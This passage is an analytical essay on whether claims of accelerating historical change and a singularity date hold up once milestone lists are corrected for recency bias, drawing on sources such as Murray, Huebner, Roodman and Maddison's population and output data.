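Most of the other evidence about earlier observers comes from thought experiments. In The Technium, Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, he would have found a singularity happening then. Kelly thinks someone could have found the same when radio was invented or when cities first appeared, and that charts drawn in 3006 will still show a singularity approaching.

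Franklin died in 1790, but the claim can still be tested on modern data. Suppose he had known the entries in Modis's 2026 table up to and including the industrial revolution in 1800. On average, each gap between them is about 40 percent as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the milestones would converge around 1995. Franklin might not have recognised the industrial revolution as a milestone yet. Without it, the same method gives a convergence date of about 2186.

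Neither date is near 1800, so Kelly's claim does not hold if Modis's list is simply cut short. It would hold if Franklin had made his own list and favoured recent events, as modern compilers may do, but this assumes the bias the example is supposed to demonstrate. Nobody knows what Franklin would have listed, and it cannot be inferred from Modis's table, because Modis chose the older entries with two more centuries of hindsight.

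Lanier's series of social reforms is closer to a real observation. Born in 1960, he remembers a "giddy feeling" of accelerating social change during his childhood. He says many people were deeply disappointed when it did not continue, and that nobody thought to plot the reforms at the time. His list, made in 2000, includes gay rights and animal rights. An observer in 1968 would probably have left out both, because gay rights became a mass movement after the Stonewall riots of June 1969 and the modern animal rights movement took off in the 1970s. Lanier's memory is some evidence that people in the 1960s felt history speeding up, but the convergence on 1969 comes from his later list.

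Drum tested Kurzweil's argument by extending the line on an existing chart. As he describes it in Washington Monthly, the chart showed several thousand years between agriculture and the wheel but only a few decades between the telephone and the computer. His extended line showed inventions arriving weekly, so he asked why the singularity was not already imminent, when Kurzweil had put it forty years away. Drum still agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming.

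Kurzweil rejected Drum's extension and also argued that forecasters should plot trends against ordinary time, as he had done with how long devices from the telephone to the mobile phone took to reach mass use. This fairly answers Drum's complaint about the date, but Kurzweil assumed the past acceleration that critics alleging recency bias dispute.

### Would a Roman have predicted the same date?

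Alexander (2019), in *1960*, makes the opposite claim to Kelly's. In his graph of world economic growth, the economy's doubling time falls from prehistory until about 1960, along a nearly straight line pointing to the early twenty-first century. He writes that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian, a Victorian and a Soviet economist under Stalin would all have predicted that period. He says the predicted date sometimes moved by a century or two, but never more.

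If observers at different times would have calculated the same date, that would be strong evidence against a perspective artifact. Alexander's simplified example shows how this could happen. A population of 100 million in AD 1 doubles by 1000, again by 1500, and again by 1750. If the doubling times kept halving, growth would become infinite in 2000, and observers in 1500 and 1750 would both calculate that date.

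But Alexander does not cite any figures that the Egyptian or the Roman had. He gives the Egyptian "modern techniques and methodologies", and says the Roman could have used the economic data of Roman times, but does not specify those data. Governments began measuring national output systematically only in the twentieth century, and Alexander's graph uses a modern reconstruction of the ancient economy. So he is claiming that a modern dataset, cut off at earlier dates, would still point to the early twenty-first century. That would be an interesting result, but it would not show what anyone in the past could have seen.

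Small errors would also have ruined the Roman's prediction. Suppose Alexander's simplified series went further back, with one doubling that took 4,000 years and a second that took 2,000 and ended in AD 1. A Roman with perfect data would predict infinite growth in about 2000. If he thought the second doubling had taken 2,200 years, he would predict about 2689, and if he thought it had taken 1,800, about 1473. An error of 10 percent in one figure could move the date by about 500 to 700 years, and his figures were surely further off than that. Even in 1922, the book on stone tools implied that the Acheulean style was about 75,000 years old, whereas archaeologists now date its beginning to more than 1.5 million years ago.

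The graph may also make the date look more stable than it is. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. Alexander calls the choice of 2020 arbitrary and says that plotting doubling times against the size of the economy gives a similar pattern. But on this graph, as on Kurzweil's charts, a straight line sloping down can reach zero only at the year the axis counts back from. A better test would fit separate curves to the data up to AD 100, 1400 and 1850, and let the convergence date vary. Alexander does not report doing this, and he labels the essay "very speculative".

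Adams is perhaps the closest match to Alexander's Victorian, since he was born the year after Victoria became queen and had real figures for the growth of power. From those figures he got a constant doubling time and no convergence date. His alternative date of about 2025 is close to Korotayev's 2029 and Panov's 2027, but he got it by supposing that the Mechanical Phase would last until 2000, and he preferred 1921.

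### The comparison that is missing

No one appears to have systematically compared milestone lists from different centuries, although suitable material exists, including old chronologies and histories of the world. Ludwig Darmstaedter's German handbook of 1908, for example, lists discoveries and inventions year by year.

The best approach would be to compare how lists from different dates treat the same two periods. For example, one could count the eighteenth-century and nineteenth-century entries in inventories compiled in 1900 and 2000. The number of important events in those centuries is the same for both compilers, so if the ratio of eighteenth-century to nineteenth-century entries differs between the inventories, the difference must come from the compilers or their evidence.

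Under the 1/age rule, the ratio of nineteenth-century to eighteenth-century entries should be higher in the 1900 inventory than in the 2000 inventory. In 1900, the midpoints of the two centuries were 50 and 150 years in the past, so the nineteenth century would have an advantage of three to one. By 2000, they were 150 and 250 years in the past, and the advantage would have fallen to about 1.7 to one. If the 2000 inventory had twice as many entries for the nineteenth century as for the eighteenth, the 1900 inventory should have about 3.6 times as many. Without recency bias, the ratio should be about two in both.

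The inventories would need hundreds of entries, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance in a list of 14 milestones. They would also need to cover similar subjects, since a chronology of kings and battles is hard to compare with one of machines. If compilers copied from earlier lists, the ratios would look more stable than if each compiler had judged independently.

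## Does acceleration survive correction?

Until someone compares lists from different centuries, any correction for recency bias has to start from sources compiled in roughly our own time. Some corrections restrict what can go on a list, while others replace the list with a measured quantity, such as population.

### Stopping the list early

A compiler can avoid judging events too early by leaving out the most recent decades. The political scientist Charles Murray did this in *Human Accomplishment* (2003), which counted the leading figures in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950. For each field, he collected encyclopaedias, histories and biographical dictionaries, and called anyone who appeared in at least half of them a "significant figure". He scored each figure by how much space the sources gave them. Murray stopped at 1950 because he thought verdicts on more recent work, such as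 string theory or Andy Warhol's art, were little better than guesses.

One of his examples shows how badly such guesses can age. In 1899, the editor of London's *Daily Telegraph* chose the 100 best novels in the world with the help of learned consultants. Of the list's 61 authors, only 27 qualify as significant figures in Murray's inventory, and 17 do not appear in any of his 20 sources on Western literature.

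A cut-off does little to correct for fading attention. Murray used the rate of decline in the 1978 news almanac to calculate that 1800–1850 would get only 35 percent as much coverage as 1900–1950 because it was a century older. The 1/age rule gives the same figure, since the midpoints of those periods were 153 and 53 years old in 1978. Murray says he is not sure how much of this bias remains in his own data.

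Milestone lists have the same problem, because removing recent entries barely changes the pattern of acceleration. The steady but biased history described earlier produced a list with entries in 1600, 1800, 1900 and 1950, converging on 2000. Without the 1950 entry, the gaps are 200 and 100 years, which still converge on 2000. A 50-year cut-off would remove the Internet and AI from Modis's 2026 table. The remaining gaps would still shrink, from 400,000 years to 46, but the convergence date would move from 2046 to about 1980, which has already passed.

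Murray found that the number of significant figures rose rapidly between 1700 and 1950, but the number per head of the Western population fell, usually from some point in the nineteenth century. He argues that the true fall was steeper, because attention to recent figures has had less time to fade, which should inflate the later counts. This reasoning is sound, since inflated later counts would make the fall look smaller. They would also exaggerate the rise in the total, so that finding is less secure.

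Milestone lists count total achievements, so a fall in achievements per person does not refute them. Gwern's *Scientific stagnation* illustrates this with world population, which grew about 3.75-fold between 1900 and 2000. If the number of scientists had grown only that much and each had become half as productive, they would still have produced more than 1.8 times as many results in 2000 as in 1900.

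The main criticism of Murray's method is that reference works share a canon and copy from one another, so their coverage of people may not reflect what those people achieved. Murray replies that scores from different halves of his sources agree closely, with a typical reliability of 0.93. This shows that another set of late twentieth-century sources would give similar results. It cannot reveal a bias that all those sources share, just as adding more milestone lists cannot reveal a bias common to the lists.

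Murray's results also depend on what he chose to count. The blog post *Human Accomplishment by Charles Murray* (broncobilli, 2016) quotes a passage in which he accepts that a measure of impact on daily life would have gone "through the roof". He wanted to measure advances in knowledge, and by that standard the internal combustion engine was similar to many other developments of its time. Milestone lists usually mix the two standards. Modis's table, for example, puts the car and modern physics in the same entry.

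### Counting entries in one reference work

Pooling lists from different fields can create an acceleration that none of them shows separately. Taking every entry from a single book avoids this. *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) uses a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 8,583 events. Huebner divided the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages by world population and fitted a modified bell curve, in which innovation per person peaked in 1873.

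Huebner, a physicist, concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit. He estimated that it had reached 85 percent of that limit by 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. According to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Huebner had long been struck by how slowly promised advances arrived. But his expectations could not have affected which events were in the book, because other people had compiled it.

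The table gives the rate per person and the total, based on Huebner's fitted curve and standard population estimates. The last column shows what the total would be if attention in 2004 had faded under the modified 1/age rule, with the 29-year delay that matches Modis's older list.

| Year | Events a year per billion people | Events a year | Events a year, corrected for fading attention (1900 = 100) |
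|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 46 |
| 1700 | 10.4 | 6.3 | 62 |
| 1800 | 14.4 | 13 | 89 |
| 1900 | 15.7 | 26 | 100 |
| 1950 | 13.1 | 34 | 82 |
| 2000 | 5.9 | 36 | 35 |

The uncorrected total doubled in both the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, then grew much more slowly. The same data show a decline per person and a continued rise in the total for most of the twentieth century.

With the correction, the total only about doubles between 1600 and 1900, then falls by almost two thirds by 2000. That would mean the world produced fewer important developments in science and technology in 2000 than in 1600, which is hard to believe. The correction is probably too strong for this book, whose compilers may have favoured recent events less than the rule assumes. Applying a standard correction is therefore risky without separate evidence of how biased the list is.

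Huebner's method works only if the compilers used the same standard for every period, and he gives good evidence that they did not. The book has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, or about one in 25 of the events his curve implies for those years. He argues that removing such minor entries would make the decline steeper. But the compilers may also have missed recent work whose importance was not yet clear, or combined the many advances behind a complicated invention into a single entry. Murray considered a similar objection about radio, which depended on many separate advances but could easily appear as one event.

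The choice of denominator also matters. Huebner admits that much of the world's population lives in poor countries that contribute little to new technology. As a check, he divided US patents by the US population and found a peak in 1916. According to Reason (2005), this rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999.

The futurist John Smart replied in a review that the recovery had gone further, using newer figures to put patents per head at 95 percent of their 1914 peak (discussed online in stbalbach 2005, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*). A decline that nearly disappears within two decades is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent laws changed considerably over the period, so a rise in patents is not strong evidence of faster innovation either.

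Smart also suggested that innovation becomes harder to notice once people have adequate housing and transport and turn to less tangible goals, such as status and entertainment. If so, recent innovations would be less noticeable than old ones, which is the opposite of recency bias. This is possible but difficult to test, because an absence of visible innovation would count as evidence for it.

The Adam Smith Institute also reports a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and Murray's. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both men divided by rapidly growing populations, which would probably have produced some agreement whatever their sources contained.

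Changing sources partway through a series creates further problems. *Inventive processes in nature* plots inventions per billion people using a historical timeline for the first seven points and patents for the last two. It assumes that 2 percent of patent applications lead to something people use. If the true figure were 4 percent, the last two points would double and the first seven would stay the same.

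Huebner's curve falls to three events a year per billion people in 2024, the highest level reached in the Dark Ages. To test this properly, the same compilers would have to extend the list to the same standard. Modis would presumably disagree with Huebner, since he counts AI as a milestone of the highest importance and dates it to 2023. Huebner had named AI among the inventions that might increase the rate again.

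### Comparing equal lifetimes

Comparing periods of equal length prevents the false speed-up that can come from comparing rates over long and short intervals. Nordmann (2008), a philosopher born in 1956, applied this idea to his own family in *Singular Simplicity*, arguing that his grandmother had seen more technological progress than he had. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. He had mainly seen the growth of information technology, along with the contraceptive pill and other reproductive technologies.

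However, Nordmann compared about 80 years of his grandmother's life with only 52 of his own. When she was 52, in the 1930s, she had not yet seen nuclear power or electronic computers, and antibiotics were barely in use. A fair comparison would have to wait until Nordmann is about 80, in the mid-2030s.

In Modis's 2026 table, someone who lived from 1885 to 1965 saw two milestones (1903 and 1949), and someone who lived from 1945 to 2025 saw three (1949, 1995 and 2023). The 2023 milestone, AI, accounts for the whole difference, and it was only three years old when Modis published the table. These two 80-year lives therefore show a slight acceleration only if the early judgement that AI is a milestone proves right.

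The windows also leave open how finely to divide events. One of Nordmann's readers initially agreed with him, then compiled a long list of changes since about 1957. The list has separate entries for audio cassettes, the Walkman, CDs and MP3 players, whereas "electric light" is a single entry in the grandmother's life. Either side could win if its inventions were split into more entries and the other side's were merged.

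Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, made a similar comparison within physics. He thought the field might have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, even though the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years. He relied on impression rather than measurement, but offered a model of how this could happen.

In the model, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time with equal amounts of effort, and each picks the remaining discoveries with the highest total importance that this effort allows. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Progress therefore stays steady only if more and more people join the field. The model assumes a fixed stock of discoveries, so it cannot show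 whether new fields appear fast enough to replace old ones. Chollet thinks new fields follow the same pattern but has no data on this.

Cold Takes' *Where's Today's Beethoven?* quotes a finding that scientists think the most important breakthroughs have come at a nearly constant rate over the past century, despite a vast increase in money and effort. The finding concerns the total number of breakthroughs, not the number per scientist, so it counts against a recent acceleration in science. The scientists may have underrated the newest work, but recency bias, which critics usually suspect, would have made them overrate it.

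### Choosing the criterion first

A compiler can choose a criterion and list every event that meets it, instead of judging which events mattered most. Salience and early judgement then have little influence on which events qualify, though lost evidence can still hide some of them. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, divides the history of life on Earth by how information is stored and transmitted. DNA came first, then human minds and language, then writing and other artefacts. He dates these stages to about 5 billion, 5 million and 5,000 years ago, so each is 1,000 times more recent than the one before.

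Three entries give only two gaps, too few to measure a pace. The dates can also vary widely. LePoire rounds them deliberately, and his date of 5 million years ago is roughly when the human lineage began, long before most estimates of when people started talking. With Modis's dates for spoken language (300,000 years ago) and writing (about 3450 BC), and 4.54 billion years for the Earth, the gaps shrink so fast that the series would converge around 3430 BC, about 20 years after writing was invented.

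LePoire gets more entries by proposing six steps within each stage, each about a third as long as the one before. But the criterion does not require six steps. He takes the factor of three from earlier work on general evolutionary trends, including Panov's, so the extra entries are not an independent check on Panov's list.

He also describes another criterion, used by the scientist Tyler Volk, which counts each time separate things combined into a larger unit. It gives twelve steps, five of them in the early universe. The seven on Earth run from simple cells through complex cells, multicellular organisms and animal groups to human tribes, farming villages and states. The gaps between these steps would certainly be much shorter in human history than in the history of life. But since the last step is the formation of states, the criterion can't show whether change sped up during the last few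 thousand years.

A criterion strict enough to exclude the compiler's judgement therefore leaves too few entries. When the criterion was chosen also matters, because someone who already knows that writing, printing and computers were important may find it natural to measure information.

### Population, output and energy

World population, output per head and energy use can be measured without a list of events. A population estimate counts an inventor and a peasant equally, and nobody has to decide whether last year's births will matter in a century. Judging importance too soon and the salience of recent events therefore cannot inflate the recent figures.

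The table shows average yearly growth, based on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates from 2007.

| Period | World population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.02% | about 0% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.40% | 0.54% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.80% | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.93% | 0.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 1973–2003 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

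Output per head grew about ten times as fast in 1820–1870 as in the three centuries before. Population and output per head both grew fastest in 1950–1973 and have grown more slowly since. The United Nations estimates that population has grown by less than 1 percent a year since 2020. Energy use roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose roughly tenfold in the twentieth.

These measures still involve some judgement. Huebner cites figures by the economist Bradford DeLong in which output per head rose 9.6-fold between 1900 and 2000. In Maddison's figures it rose only about fivefold, mainly because DeLong makes a larger allowance for new kinds of goods. Judging how much antibiotics or telephones improved people's lives is similar to judging how important those inventions were. Energy is easier to add up, but it is a poor measure of complexity. LePoire notes that a human brain runs on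 20 watts, while computers need far more energy and are less complex.

The bigger problem is uncertainty in the ancient data. Published estimates of world population range from 170 to 400 million for AD 1 and from 254 to 345 million for AD 1000. Depending on which figures are right, population could have grown by 0.07 percent a year over that millennium or shrunk by 0.05 percent. Estimates for 10,000 BC range from 1 to 10 million, which implies growth of between 0.03 and 0.06 percent a year from then until AD 1. So we cannot tell from these estimates whether growth sped up or slowed down after AD 1.

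Output and energy provide little check on this. Few records of total output survive from before 1800, so economists often multiply the estimated population by an income close to subsistence. Estimates of early energy use also depend on how many people burned wood and kept animals. For ancient times, the population, output and energy figures therefore rest mostly on the same uncertain population estimates. Radiocarbon dates offer some independent evidence, but they need the corrections for lost sites discussed earlier.

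### One law or several jumps?

The researcher David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In its simplest form, this kind of model makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is output and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and has no convergence date. If *B* is greater than zero, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before, and output becomes infinite at a particular date. With *B* equal to 1, each doubling takes half as long, as in Alexander's simplified example.

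Roodman added random shocks, so the model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. Its median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not expect this to happen, and took it as a sign that the model omitted something, such as limits on natural resources. The model also underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and overestimated it in recent decades. Errors that stay in the same direction for decades suggest that independent shocks were not the only cause.

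In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel questioned whether such a law existed. He argued that the standard population figures for early periods are so unreliable that fitting a smooth curve to them shows very little, and that archaeological data do not clearly support the curve either. In his view, we can be confident that growth increased around the industrial revolution, but not that it had been rising steadily since the beginning of agriculture. One or a few separate jumps could explain the evidence about as well as a steady rise.

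If growth rises with the size of the economy, the same process should produce further acceleration unless something stops it, whereas a single jump at the industrial revolution gives no particular reason to expect another. Maddison's figures for output per head look more like a jump, since they barely change before 1820, but they partly reflect the assumption that incomes were near subsistence. His population figures rise more gradually, which fits a smooth law better, but they depend on the ancient estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

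### Three claims about acceleration

*Change has been faster since about 1800 than before.* This claim survives well. Population, output and energy all support it, and the increase is far larger than the plausible errors in the figures for recent centuries. Nordmann objects that economic growth since about 1750 reflects new markets and a finer division of labour rather than technological progress. This is a fair objection to using output as a measure of technology, but he also points out that child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during his grandmother's life, a change that can be measured without a list of inventions. Huebner, Murray and Chollet dispute how innovation has changed since the nineteenth century, but none shows that change was as fast before 1800.

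The evidence that change sped up smoothly over thousands of years is much weaker. Population growth must have been very slow on average before AD 1, or the population would have been far larger, so there has been some acceleration over the whole period. But the population estimates are too rough to show whether it was smooth. The smoothness of milestone lists does not help, because a compiler who groups older events more broadly would produce it anyway.

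The claim that the acceleration converges on a particular date holds up worst. Population growth was the best evidence for it, but population stopped following the converging curve in the early 1970s. The date von Foerster's group calculated, 13 November 2026, has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Korotayev and LePoire treat a convergence date only as a rough sign of when the acceleration should end, but even by that standard this date was more than sixty years late, because the population growth rate peaked in 1963, according to Huebner.
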